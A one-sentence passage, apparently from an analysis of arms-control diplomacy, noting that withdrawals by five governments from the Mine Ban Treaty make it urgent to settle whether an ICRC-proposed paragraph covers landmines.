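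The withdrawals also make it more urgent to settle whether the ICRC's proposed paragraph covers mines, because the five governments that have just left the Mine Ban Treaty will not sign a text that restores its prohibition.
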